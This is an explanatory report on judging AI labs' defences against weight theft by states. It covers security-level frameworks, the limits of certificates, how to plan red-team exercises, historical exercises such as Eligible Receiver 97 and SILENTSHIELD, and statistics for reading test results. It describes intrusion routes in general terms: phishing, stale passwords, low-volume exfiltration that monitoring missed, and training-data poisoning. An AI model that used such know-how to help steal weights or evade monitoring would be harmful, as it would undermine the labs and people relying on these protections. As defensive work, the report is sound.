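Official guidance is at an early stage. NIST took comments until 25 September 2026 on a draft, SP 800-239, that analyses threats to AI data centres and recommends basic defences. The guidance is voluntary, but the government has written earlier NIST publications into its contracts (Mondaq, *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*). NIST is also preparing its own SP 800-53 overlays for AI systems.

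### What general certificates establish

Companies often answer questions about security by pointing to a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm checks a company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. An ISO 27001 certificate shows that a company has a system for assessing its security risks, choosing controls and reviewing them regularly.

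These documents are useful evidence that a company carries out routine security tasks, such as closing the accounts of people who leave. But the company decides which parts of its business they cover, so a lab could certify the service it sells and omit the clusters where it trains new models. Neither scheme requires the company to withstand a particular attacker, and a company can pass while accepting the risk of state espionage.

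Broader lists written for AI don't necessarily cover the protection of weights in much more depth. The current AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, has 247 control objectives, of which 13 concern model security. Those 13 cover topics such as data poisoning and malicious prompts as well as protecting weights.

A security certificate may be weak evidence that a company can withstand attacks by states. Microsoft's cloud services had SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates in 2023, when hackers linked to the Chinese state broke into its email service, Exchange Online. The hackers had obtained a cryptographic key that Microsoft created in 2016, and used it to forge proof that they were legitimate users. They read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations. The State Department noticed the intrusion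 before Microsoft did.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel set up by the US government, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable. Microsoft should have retired the key in 2021, but it had stopped replacing keys of this type after the manual process caused an outage. A flaw in its software also let a key meant for consumer accounts open corporate ones. An assessor who listed every key with its age and checked which ones the servers still accepted could have spotted part of the problem without knowing any secret techniques. But Microsoft could not establish how the hackers got the key, so nobody can say which control would have stopped the theft.

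### The argument that security has no meter

In *No Security Meter for AI* (2026), the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning argues that no test score can show how secure an AI system is. It cites research from the University of California, Berkeley, in which entries got near-perfect scores on eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents without completing a single task. The institute compares AI security today with software security in 1998, when the industry concentrated on a few well-known bugs and on penetration testing. Software engineers later began reviewing code and designs, and then comparing companies' security practices, but they never found a way to measure security directly.

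The institute's objection is about AI systems, but it applies at least as well to labs. If one lab has 250 of RAND's 262 SL3 controls and another has 240, the first is not necessarily safer, because its 12 missing controls may include one that would have stopped an attacker. Nobody can convert either number into the chance of a successful theft, and judging whether security is adequate requires knowing that chance. Some controls may not work even when a lab follows them fully. Thiergart and colleagues require labs to screen incoming data for content designed to corrupt a model, but admit that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

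A review against a standard can still show what is missing with little effort. A missing control can be enough to show that a lab is not secure, even though a full list of controls doesn't prove that it is. An assessor who finds the weights on a laptop connected to the internet can reject a claim that the lab has reached SL5 without estimating a probability. She should allow for substitutes, since a lab may have blocked the same attack in another way, but she can ask the lab to show them. The Berryville Institute recommends managing risk through good assurance processes, so it objects to treating the review's result as a score rather than to the review itself.

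### Where the labs stand now

Most public estimates of the labs' security are guesses by well-informed people. In a February 2024 talk, Ladish put most labs between SL2 and SL3, and called this an "informed guess". He had worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, when he was one of two part-time members of the team. By the time of the talk the team had grown to a few dozen, and he said his view of the company since he left was an outsider's.

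In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4, and that some were well below the rest. She said this was her own estimate and none of it was publicly stated. She had more recent contact with the labs than Ladish did, but neither gave a lab-by-lab list of controls that a reader could check.

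The two estimates are similar but not independent. Both use RAND's scale, and Ladish said that conversations with people who developed the scale, including Nevo, had influenced his thinking. Both estimates are also more than a year old. RAND designed its August 2026 controls for labs to adopt within six to 12 months. This suggests that RAND expected at least some labs to have work left at SL3, but it doesn't show how secure any particular lab is.

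The companies are more specific about their security measures than about how well those measures work. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had applied its ASL-3 standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4. It described more than 100 security controls, including two-person authorisation for access to the weights and early limits on how fast data could leave. An assessor inside the company could check those claims, but they don't show that Anthropic could withstand an attack by a state, which ASL-3 did not require. Google DeepMind recommends security levels in its framework, but those recommendations don't show which level the company has reached.

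The claim that no lab has reached SL5 has better support. Nevo writes that no existing facility can both make full use of the most advanced AI and defend it against the top operations of the most capable states. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also acknowledges that current best practice falls short. Outsiders can examine evidence for this claim. The SL5 draft calls for chips that control access to their own memory and resist physical tampering. Thiergart and colleagues found that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor for that memory protection, and that commercial chip makers' security plans exclude physical attacks. A reviewer can rule out SL5 by finding one missing requirement, but would have to check hundreds of controls to place a lab at SL3.

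### Which parts of a review need state experience

Checking that controls are in place mostly requires access, time and good knowledge of AI infrastructure. An assessor from outside government can compare lists of accounts, search for forgotten copies and measure how fast data leaves an enclave. A former intelligence officer may be at a disadvantage if she expects a lab to work like an agency. Thiergart argues that government clearances are too slow for the industry, and that dividing information as strictly as secret programmes do would reduce productivity too much.

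State experience matters more for choosing controls than for checking them. The SL5 draft requires racks that weaken escaping radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. An engineer with a transmitter and a receiver can check whether a rack does this, but she can't tell whether 100 decibels is enough, or far more than necessary, without knowing what a foreign service can pick up. Thiergart and colleagues list the right amount as an open question. Their shielding rules draw on two NSA documents, one of them from 1992, and their references link to copies on private websites. Someone with current secret knowledge might quickly settle how much shielding is needed. Nevo notes that the US government has also declined to share some of its methods for protecting hardware against tampering.

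An expert can recommend a security control without revealing the reason for it. In the 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher for government and business, to resist a method of attack that its researchers had discovered and the NSA had asked them to keep secret. Academics did not publish the method until 1990. Banks could use the cipher correctly for years without knowing why its tables of numbers had been chosen. But the NSA had also persuaded IBM that a 56-bit key was long enough, and in 1998 a privacy group built a machine that found one in less than three days. Users who didn't know the agency's reasons couldn't easily tell which of its advice was good.

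Some checks also need rare expertise. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to inspect critical hardware with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. An ordinary auditor can confirm that the lab took the X-rays, but may not know whether they would show a state's alteration to a chip. Similarly, when a lab vets staff, the auditor can confirm that it interviewed an applicant's referees, but only an intelligence agency can search its files for signs that the applicant works for a foreign service.

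## Running a red-team attack on a lab

A review can show that a lab has its controls in place, but not whether they would together stop an attacker. To test this, the lab can authorise a red team to attack it. Hardly any records of such attacks on AI labs are public, so the best evidence comes from the US government's attacks on its own networks. In Eligible Receiver 97, an exercise in June 1997, an NSA team broke into the Pentagon's computers. In 2023 a team from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks, spent about eight months on an exercise called SILENTSHIELD against a large, unnamed federal agency.

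### The objective and the rules

The lab and the testers first agree on an objective specific enough that they won't later dispute whether the team reached it. For model weights, the objective could be to copy a dummy weight file to a computer outside the lab. The file contains random numbers, but it should be as large as a real model's weight file and have the same protection. A small file could get past a limit on outgoing data that would delay the theft of a real model for months. To test the protection of research secrets, the lab can plant an invented memo. To test integrity, it can let the team try to add a harmless, marked document to a training dataset.

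A looser objective, such as "get as far as you can", may turn up weaknesses that nobody had thought of. But if the team gets an administrator's password and no file, the lab has to guess whether the team could have used the password to steal the weights.

The team then needs written permission from everyone who controls a system or building it may enter. Kaplan (2016) recounts in *Inside the NSA's Shockingly Successful Simulated Hack of the U.S. Military* that the NSA's director needed a year to get approval for Eligible Receiver. The Pentagon's top lawyer doubted that the attack was legal until NSA lawyers pointed to a presidential directive that allowed such tests with the defence secretary's written consent. The law lets CISA look for weaknesses in federal agencies' systems without their permission, but gives it no such power over a private lab.

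Permission may not protect testers if it comes from someone without the authority to give it. In 2019, police in Iowa arrested two testers from the security company Coalfire inside a county courthouse at night. The state's court administration had hired them, but the county owned the building. Prosecutors dropped the charges months later. A lab that rents space in another company's data centre could put its testers in the same position.

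The rules also cover what the team must not do, who can stop the exercise, and how the lab will tell the testers apart from real intruders. The last rule matters because real intruders may break in during the test. During Eligible Receiver, the NSA team found strangers with French internet addresses breaking into the same networks. Defenders therefore need a private way to ask a trusted insider whether an intrusion is part of the test.

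### Who knows about the test

If the lab announces the test, its engineers can help the testers and stop them from breaking anything important. This is a good way to find many flaws quickly, but it can't show whether the defenders would notice an unexpected intruder. To learn that, the lab has to keep the test secret from them, though a few insiders usually know, such as an executive who can stop it, a lawyer and one senior member of the security staff.

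Keeping the secret can be awkward. Richard Marshall, the NSA lawyer who had to approve each step of Eligible Receiver, learned during the exercise that he was under investigation for espionage. A colleague had noticed his odd hours and frequent use of an encrypted phone. The official who told him already knew of the exercise and had briefed one security officer, who had to keep pretending to investigate Marshall until the exercise ended.

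A lab's defenders might believe a red-team attack is real and shut down a training run that costs millions of dollars. Someone at the lab who knows about the exercise can step in before they do, but the record should then show that the defenders had caught the red team.

### Scenarios and starting access

A scenario describes which attacker the testers are imitating, what that attacker wants and which methods it would use. Financial regulators' programmes such as CBEST in Britain and TIBER-EU in the European Union base scenarios on threat intelligence about each bank. A lab that wants its testers to imitate a state also needs information about how that state operates, but a private team could get this from a government briefing without including any officials.

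The lab also chooses how much access the team starts with. An outside-entry test begins with no access, as most real attacks do. In an assumed-breach test, the lab gives the team something a real attacker would first have to obtain, such as an ordinary employee's laptop, a contractor's login or a researcher's account.

The main argument for assuming a breach is that a state can keep trying to get in for longer than any tester. If each attempt has an independent chance *a* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

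*1 − (1 − a)ⁿ*

Suppose each attempt to break into a lab has a 5 per cent chance of success. A team with time for four attempts has a 19 per cent chance of getting in, while a state that makes 40 has an 87 per cent chance. These figures are invented, and real attempts are not independent, because a defender who spots one may block the next. But they illustrate how a short test can use all its attempts trying to get in and never test the controls around the model weights.

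An assumed-breach test does not examine the outer defences, and its result depends heavily on the starting point. If the lab hands over an administrator's account and the team reaches the weights, managers may object that no attacker would have had that account. Banerjee and Aarne suggest varying the starting point in tests where machine-learning specialists try to corrupt a model. The testers begin with full access, plenty of time and knowledge of the defences, and the lab removes some of these advantages in each later round. The round in which defenders begin to catch the testers indicates the minimum defences a lab needs. The same method would work for tests of whether a team can steal the weights.

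### Running the attack

A test of a few weeks is cheap and disrupts little, but a test of several months lets the team wait for a careless moment and move slowly enough that its actions look like normal activity. In a 2022 exercise at a large infrastructure operator, a CISA team had a workable plan for reaching one sensitive system but ran out of time after about three months, when a real attacker would have kept going.

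Long tests carry a risk, because any hole the team uses stays open to others. In SILENTSHIELD, the team got in through a web server with a known flaw and promptly told the agency's trusted insiders about the flaw. The agency took more than two weeks to install the available patch. In that time, someone published code for exploiting the flaw, and CISA found that an unknown third party had also exploited it.

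Attacking the live network is the only way to find forgotten copies of the weights or accounts missing from the network diagrams. But some attacks are too dangerous to try on real systems. Banerjee and Aarne want red teams to practice corrupting a model only on replicas, because tampering with a real training run could ruin the model irreversibly, though they aren't sure replicas are realistic enough. To test for theft, the red team can try to steal a dummy file from the live network, which avoids most of the danger.

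The lab also has to decide whether the team may try to deceive staff and get into buildings, or may only attack computer systems. Calling staff under a false name or trying to follow someone through a locked door can embarrass employees and damage their trust in the lab. Excluding these methods makes the test less disruptive, but it leaves out some of the easiest routes, especially to research secrets that employees know.

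### The detection record, the review and the retest

Throughout the attack, the testers keep a timestamped log of their actions. Afterwards, the lab checks each entry against its own records to see whether a system recorded the action, whether that raised an alert, and whether anyone read the alert and acted on it.

SILENTSHIELD shows why these questions need separate answers. CISA reports that its team went undetected for the whole five-month covert phase. People at the target agency had noticed parts of the intrusion, but nobody recognised it as a whole. The agency's security software blocked several of the team's tools, including the first malicious attachment, but staff didn't always check the alerts. System administrators spent weeks investigating strange behaviour on some servers but never told the security centre. The team watched them searching and moved its tools elsewhere.

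Once the team had reached its objectives, it began to imitate less skilled attackers, hoping the defenders would notice. This is a useful way to end a secret test because it shows how noisy an intruder has to be before the defenders respond.

The team then spent three months working with the defenders. It met them weekly but did not say which machines and files it had used, so that the defenders would have to develop their own ways of finding them. The defenders had already written rules to catch one of the team's tools, but those rules had missed the six other sets of software the team was using to control its access.

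Fixes made after a red-team attack also need testing. The declassified briefing *Eligible Receiver 97-1* reports that, after that exercise, the NSA gave the Defense Information Systems Agency about 80 per cent of its list of vulnerabilities while still compiling the rest. Technical staff visited the commands that the team had attacked, and the Joint Staff planned to test the recommended fixes in later exercises.

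A weakness can remain after an engineer has written the fix. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes an internal effort in which more than 250 people used the company's models to find and fix flaws across its systems. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day, but follow-up checks found that not all the fixes engineers had approved were running across the company's systems. The effort involved no outside attacker, but the same problem could leave weaknesses found by a red team open to attack. Testers should therefore repeat the original attack on the running system.

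### What the rules usually exclude

Labs do not publish the rules of their tests, but contracts for commercial red teams usually exclude several methods that a state can use.

| Usually excluded | Reason | What a state can do |
|---|---|---|
| Bribery, threats and blackmail | They are crimes and would harm staff | Recruit or coerce an insider over several years |
| Employees' homes and personal devices | The employer cannot give permission | Use them to reach the lab |
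| Suppliers and partners | Each would have to agree | Attack the weakest one first |
| Intercepting phone and internet traffic | No client can authorise it | Do so under its own laws |
| Damage to equipment or real models | The cost and the danger | Sabotage them |

Bringing in a government team removes only some of these limits. American officials could not lawfully blackmail a lab's researchers for a test either. But legal authority helps when an attack crosses from one organisation to another. In SILENTSHIELD, the team used the agency's network to break into the network of a partner organisation, also part of the federal government. CISA notes that ordinary assessments rarely test such routes, because of who owns the networks and what the contracts allow. An attacker could get into a lab through a cloud company or data-labelling firm in a similar way, and a private tester would need consent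 from both the lab and the supplier to try it.

### Eligible Receiver 97

The NSA's lawyers placed only one restriction on the 25-member team: it had to use publicly available equipment and software. Security Magazine's *Four Days in June*, based on interviews with Marshall and the NSA's then deputy director, adds that this ruled out secret zero-days. Marshall had to persuade senior government lawyers that the exercise wouldn't reveal the agency's techniques. The team attacked real military networks, but its attack on civilian power and telephone systems took place only on paper.

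The team prepared for three and a half months. The organisers had set aside two weeks for the attack, with the option of two more, but it was over in four days. On the first day, the team broke into the National Military Command Center, which would transmit the president's orders in a war. Kaplan writes that many computers had no password and others had passwords such as "12345". Team members found more passwords by searching through rubbish. The hardest target was the Joint Staff's intelligence directorate, where someone gave the password to a team member who phoned, said he was from the IT department, and asked for it.

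Accounts differ on how far the team got. Kaplan writes that it penetrated the defence establishment's entire network, while Security Magazine reports that it took full control of more than 35 government networks. The declassified slides in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97* state only that the team intruded into "many computer systems". They also record that the military had little ability to detect or assess the attacks. According to Kaplan, the only person who responded effectively was a Marine technical officer who saw that his server was behaving oddly and disconnected it.

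Keith Abernethy, who chose the team's targets, later estimated that the team had used only about 30 per cent of what it could have. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) takes this figure from a declassified video. Abernethy was judging his own team's restraint, and outsiders have no way to check his estimate.

At a briefing after Eligible Receiver, the deputy defence secretary asked who was responsible for fixing the problem, and nobody could tell him. The weaknesses were still there in February 1998, eight months after the exercise, when intruders got into military computers across the country through a well-known flaw. Officials considered whether the intrusion was preparation for a coordinated attack, perhaps connected with operations in the Gulf. The FBI traced it to two 16-year-old boys in California, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that it confirmed the exercise's findings.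 In December 1998 the Pentagon set up its first joint command for defending its networks, which later became part of US Cyber Command.

### CISA's exercises

The SILENTSHIELD team also relied mostly on ordinary weaknesses. The flaw in the web server gave the team control of one part of the agency's network, but the team could not get from there into the main Windows network. It got in by sending a malicious email to staff who regularly dealt with the public. It then found a file that a former employee had left on a shared drive, listing passwords for several powerful accounts. Two of those passwords were more than eight years old. The team eventually used the passwords in the file to take over the whole Windows network, including the agency's most sensitive servers.

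A bug in one of the team's tools accidentally sent eight gigabytes of data across the network in a single afternoon, and the agency's monitoring did not flag it as unusual. At that rate, copying one terabyte of model weights would take 125 afternoons, which is less than the five months the team operated covertly. The agency might have noticed a transfer that long, but its monitoring gave little reason to expect that.

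CISA blamed poor separation between parts of the network, inadequate records, security work scattered among teams that didn't talk to each other, and a habit of searching only for known tools. One control, the agency's system for managing accounts, did slow the team down. It blocked several common ways of reusing stolen credentials, so the team had to look for accounts not enrolled in it. Afterwards the agency removed more than 30 per cent of its service accounts (accounts used by software instead of people) and rebuilt some groups of servers from scratch.

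CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (November 2024) describes a red-team exercise that an infrastructure organisation requested. The team got in through a remote-control program that an earlier security tester had left on a server. It then took over a domain controller (a server that decides who may log in) and a control screen for industrial equipment. The organisation's leaders had also given low priority to a vulnerability that their own security staff had identified, because they misjudged the risk.

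In the 2022 exercise, the operator did not detect the red team even when the team tried to provoke a response. But a routine control, which required a second proof of identity, kept the team out of one of the sensitive systems it was targeting.

### What ordinary weaknesses do to the case for state expertise

Most of this success came from weak passwords, unpatched software and staff who believed a false story. A competent private firm looks for the same weaknesses. The NSA had secret tools that no private company could match, but the rules kept it from using them, and it succeeded without them. The exercises therefore give little support to the strong claim that only state agencies can find the weaknesses that matter.

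An agency testing a lab might well have to hold back its secret zero-days. The lab's monitoring could record any that it used, and the agency might then lose a tool it wanted to use abroad. A lab that invites the NSA to test it may therefore not face all of the NSA's tools.

But the exercises don't show that state expertise is unnecessary. Attackers tend to use the easiest method that works, so a team testing a poorly defended network can succeed without trying difficult methods. A lab that had fixed its passwords, patched its servers and isolated its weights would be harder to break into, and none of these exercises shows what a state team could find there that a private team would miss. No private team attacked the same networks for comparison, either.

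Publicly known methods can also take skill to use. To stay hidden for five months, the SILENTSHIELD team used more than seven remote-control tools, some custom-made, and disguised its traffic as normal activity.

The published cases are probably not typical, because an agency has more reason to publish an exercise that revealed serious problems than one in which its team failed to get in. Military networks in 1997 and an old federal network in 2023 may also have been easier to attack than a modern lab's network.

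This evidence favours having private testers attack a lab first, until they stop finding easy ways in. Using scarce state operators before then would waste their time on weaknesses that private testers could find.

A government team may still be more persuasive. Kaplan writes that Air Force technicians had been detecting real intrusions into military networks for some time, but few senior officers cared until the head of the NSA team played them recordings of officers giving away passwords. Banerjee and Aarne, who cite Eligible Receiver as a precedent, want intelligence-community teams to start with one or two volunteer labs, partly to build similar momentum for reform. They would classify the results and share anonymised lessons among the labs. Classification would keep useful details from attackers, but the public would have to trust the results without seeing them.

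### What labs have disclosed

In March 2025, OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* announced that the security company SpecterOps was running continuous simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. This appears to be the only disclosure by a leading lab in 2025 or 2026 that names an outside firm attacking its own infrastructure. OpenAI did not give the objective, so readers can't tell whether anyone tried to steal the model weights. It also did not disclose the starting access, the results, or whether its defenders knew about the attacks in advance.

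SpecterOps (2026) also names OpenAI as an organisation it has worked with. It said this in April, when OpenAI chose it as one of the first members of a programme that gives security companies access to models with advanced hacking abilities. SpecterOps now gets a benefit from its client beyond the fee, which is relevant to judging its independence but doesn't make its tests any less rigorous.

Anthropic has written more about red-teaming, but mostly of its models' safeguards. Anthropic's *Previous goals* marks a goal called "World-class internal red-teaming" as completed on 6 October 2026. That goal was to get better at finding ways round the safeguards against misuse, not to attack the company's own network. A separate goal, with a target date of July 2027, is to harden internal systems against attempts to compromise the weights or training. Anthropic names no outside team to test the result.

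To avoid helping attackers, the company leaves some details out of the public version of its plans, though its full-time employees and board can read them. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason not to publish a list of weaknesses, but a weaker reason not to say who attacked the network, for how long, from what starting point, and whether they reached the objective.

Government testers have also worked with both companies, mainly on their models and products. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute tested its safeguards, and recommends giving such testers deep access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work closer to conventional security testing. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates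 a computer for its user, which could have let an attacker take control of that computer. Finding them took hacking skill, but the testers were examining a commercial product and were not trying to reach OpenAI's model weights.

### How exercises go wrong

The most common way to get a reassuring result is to leave the weak places out of the test. For example, a red team whose rules excluded suppliers would never have tried the route that a few contractors used at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the contractors, who worked at companies that label data for Anthropic, exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including one of Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks until an outsider tipped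 off Anthropic in April 2026. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip, and nobody took any weights.

An assessor can spot a narrow scope by comparing the rules with the map of weights and access from the earlier review. The lab should explain why any system that can reach the weights is outside the rules. The assessor should also ask for a list of the routes the testers wanted to try but the lab refused.

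Defenders sometimes learn that a test is coming and prepare for it, as nuclear plants did when they brought in extra guards for their exercises. In a lab, the signs would include a burst of patching just before the test, unusually full night shifts, and staff answering alerts in minutes instead of the usual days. An assessor can check for these by comparing the weeks of the test with the months before it.

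Defenders can also get used to one set of attackers without realizing it. In SILENTSHIELD, the defenders were used to catching internal red teams that used particular methods, and they missed nearly everything done by a team that worked differently. A lab that has hired the same red-team firm for years should be suspicious if its detection rate keeps rising, and could check by hiring a different one.

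The most wasteful failure is finding a weakness and not fixing it. The clearest sign of this is the same finding appearing in two successive reports. Another is a repair that the lab has marked as finished even though nobody has repeated the attack. The former OpenAI researcher interviewed by Harris and Harris described a flaw that red teamers had found and the company left unrepaired for months. Marshall told Security Magazine that after Eligible Receiver, the military acted on some of the lessons and postponed others for reasons of policy and money.

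Reports can also be softened before they reach the people who could pay for repairs. The first draft of the NSA team's briefing mentioned that the team had cracked the password of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The NSA's director had the line removed to avoid annoying the chairman. An assessor should therefore read the testers' original draft as well as the version that went to the board.

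## Deciding what a passed or failed test shows

A lab passes a red-team test when the attackers fail to reach their objective. If a team spends three months trying to copy a dummy weight file and fails, the test shows only that this team, with its own skills and tools, did not find a way in during that time. That is not enough for the lab to claim that it could keep out a foreign intelligence service. If the team had copied the file, the conclusion would be much firmer, because one working route to the weights proves that the lab has a weakness.

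### Why a break-in proves more than a failure

A failed test shows more than a passed one because security is a claim about the future. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that people can observe a break-in but can't observe that one will never happen. A system with no known flaws may still have undiscovered ones. Herley had used a six-character password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't show the password was strong.

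Even extensive testing leaves this doubt. In *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, Böhme (2024) gives the example of Manfred Paul, who broke into Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge in the same year at the hacking contest Pwn2Own. Chrome has about 3.5 billion users, and Google has a highly regarded team that searches for security flaws.

Adding a date makes a security claim easier to check. In principle, events can confirm or refute "nobody will steal these weights before 2028". But Herley assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it happens, and a lab can't count on noticing a spy who copies its weights.

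The same problem affects lists of required defences. A theft can show that a lab's defences were insufficient, but nothing can show that a particular defence is unnecessary, because a lab that goes without it and avoids theft may just have been lucky. Herley concludes that such lists can only grow. No experience could refute a former intelligence officer who insists that a lab needs shielded rooms, so there is good reason to ask her for evidence that states use the attack those rooms block.

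A successful attack also needs some interpretation. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, a 2018 review of tests on American military equipment, reports that some officials dismissed bad results because the testers had received more information than a real attacker would have. Test organisations and NSA officials replied that the extra information makes up for the greater time and money real attackers have. The reply is convincing if an attacker could have obtained the same information or access with more effort.

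### How much confidence a failed attack adds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, shows what a failed attack is worth. Let *c* be the assessor's confidence beforehand that the lab would withstand a state, and *d* the chance that the test team would break into a lab that would not. If any lab able to withstand a state can also withstand the test team, confidence after a failed attack is

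*c / (c + (1 − c)(1 − d))*

Suppose the assessor initially sees a 50 per cent chance that the lab is vulnerable. Suppose also that a private team would break into a vulnerable lab 40 per cent of the time, and a state-level team 90 per cent of the time. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

Suppose that 50 of 100 labs could withstand an attack by a state. The private team breaks into 20 of the 50 vulnerable labs and misses the other 30, so 80 labs pass its test. Of those 80, 50 could withstand a state, so the assessor's confidence in a lab that passes rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent. The state-level team misses only five vulnerable labs, so 55 labs pass its test, and the assessor's confidence in a lab that passes rises to about 91 per cent.

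A failed attack is therefore much more informative when the testers have state experience. That experience doesn't change what a successful attack shows, because a private team that copies the weights has proved the lab vulnerable as conclusively as the NSA could.

The assessor's starting confidence also matters. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, so an assessor might give a lab only a 10 per cent chance of withstanding a state's top-priority operation. With the same values of *d*, a failed attack would raise that estimate to 16 per cent for the private team and 53 per cent for the state-level team.

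### When repeating the test helps

Hiring several private teams looks like a good substitute for hiring one state-level team. If five teams each have an independent 40 per cent chance of breaking into a vulnerable lab, all five will fail about 8 per cent of the time. Five failures would therefore raise confidence that the lab is secure from 50 to about 93 per cent, roughly the same as one failure by the state-level team.

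This depends on the teams failing for unrelated reasons. Suppose instead that 60 per cent of vulnerable labs have only weaknesses that no private firm knows how to use, and that every private team breaks into the rest. One team would still break into 40 per cent of vulnerable labs, but the next four would fail at the same labs it did. After five failures, confidence that a lab is secure would still be 62.5 per cent.

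An assessor can look for signs of this in the teams' reports. If each new team finds weaknesses that the others missed, more tests are probably worth paying for. If the teams all find the same few weaknesses, the lab may have few others, or the teams may all lack the same technique.

An assessor should also ask for evidence of a team's ability before assigning it a 90 per cent chance, even if it works for a government. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, uses military red teams certified by the NSA. According to DOT&E's *FY19 Cybersecurity*, most of them operated at the level of a moderate threat or below, and none could routinely operate like an advanced state. Several had lost so much skill that the office could no longer use them effectively. The teams may have improved since 2019.

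A test's rules and length also affect *d*. Pentagon officials told GAO that most tests of weapon systems lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team got only 41 hours. The tests GAO reviewed did not cover counterfeit parts, and in at least one case the testers could not attack a contractor's network that the weapon relied on. When DOT&E gave teams longer access to military networks, the teams found critical vulnerabilities that nobody had detected before.

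### How many failed attacks would be enough

The calculation above divides labs into those that a state can't enter and those that a state-level team would nearly always enter. Many real labs are probably somewhere in between. If a state would succeed in one attempt out of five, the lab is inadequate under a 5 per cent limit, but it would pass four tests out of five. If all the vulnerable labs were like this, one failed state-level attack would raise confidence that a lab is adequate from 50 to only 56 per cent.

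Another calculation needs no starting confidence. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive it for small drug trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. If a team has a chance *p* of success in each attack, the probability that *n* independent attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives an upper bound on the success rate:

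*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

If the true rate were higher than this, a run of *n* failures would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. For a team exactly as capable as the adversary, the bounds are:

| Attacks, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound on the adversary's success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |

One failed attack alone can't rule out a success rate as high as 95 per cent. The earlier figure of 91 per cent confidence is consistent with this because it also relied on assumptions about the starting confidence and how easily the team would enter a vulnerable lab. Carter and Woolson similarly warn that treating a few patients without side effects doesn't show that a drug is harmless.

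It takes 59 failed attacks in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is below 5 per cent, but one success in a single attempt is enough to reject that claim with the same confidence. If each test lasted five months, like the covert phase of SILENTSHIELD, 59 consecutive tests would take almost 25 years, and the lab would change during each one.

A limit of 5 per cent per attack may also be too loose, because a state can keep trying. To keep the total risk from ten independent attacks below 5 per cent, the lab would have to hold each attack's chance of success to about 0.5 per cent. Demonstrating that would take nearly 600 test attacks, all unsuccessful.

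State-level testers can't certify through testing alone that a lab is secure enough. They can give better evidence than a weaker team, but the lab has to combine it with other kinds of evidence.

### Designs that rule out whole classes of attack

A failed attack is more convincing evidence of security if the system's design explains why it failed. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried to protect drones and other vehicles from remote hacking. DARPA first gave a red team six weeks with the vehicles and their source code. The team found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle and took control of a small quadcopter in flight.

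Researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software using methods that prevent memory errors, a large class of bugs that hackers exploit. They also proved mathematically that the quadcopter would ignore any message without valid credentials. The red team got the new source code and another six weeks, but failed to break in. In a later round, the team received full control of one part of the on-board computer but couldn't reach the flight controls from there.

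The red team's later failures are good evidence because it had succeeded against the original design and the proofs explain what had changed. But the proofs hold only if their assumptions do, and the researchers assumed that the hardware worked correctly. The rules also excluded attacks that needed physical access.

The hardware assumption later proved important. The isolation of the flight controls depended on seL4, a small operating-system core whose designers had proved that it kept programs from reading each other's secrets. Böhme recounts that the Spectre attack violated this guarantee four years after the proof. Processors save time by guessing which instructions come next, and the resulting timing differences can reveal a secret. No test of the proof's logic would have found the flaw, because it was outside the model that the proof described.

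A similar design argument applies to an AI lab that limits how fast data can leave a weight enclave. The limit would slow theft over the network through any software flaw, including an undiscovered one. The argument depends on all copies of the weights being inside enclaves, the limiting hardware working, and the thief having no other way to get data out. Testers can concentrate on those assumptions instead of trying every possible software attack.

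Mathematically proving software correct takes too much work to do for every program. Fisher and colleagues report that seL4, which has about 10,000 lines of code, took two person-years to design and write and another 11 to prove correct. A lab might do this for the few programs that control access to its weights, but not for all its research software.

### Detection rates and attacker effort

Labs can test their defenders much more often than they can stage a full attack. A tester can harmlessly imitate one step in an intrusion, such as an unapproved attempt to read a dummy weight file, and record whether anyone responds within a set time. If defenders catch all of 59 independent attempts, the same formula gives a miss rate below 5 per cent for that kind of intrusion. A lab could run that many tests in a few months.

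The attempts have to be unannounced and varied, or the defenders will learn to recognise the exercise. The lab should also count false alarms. GAO describes a warning system that correctly identified the testers' activity, but operators ignored it because its display was always red. Even a well-run programme measures only how well the lab detects the kinds of intrusion that someone thought to plant, and a state may use others.

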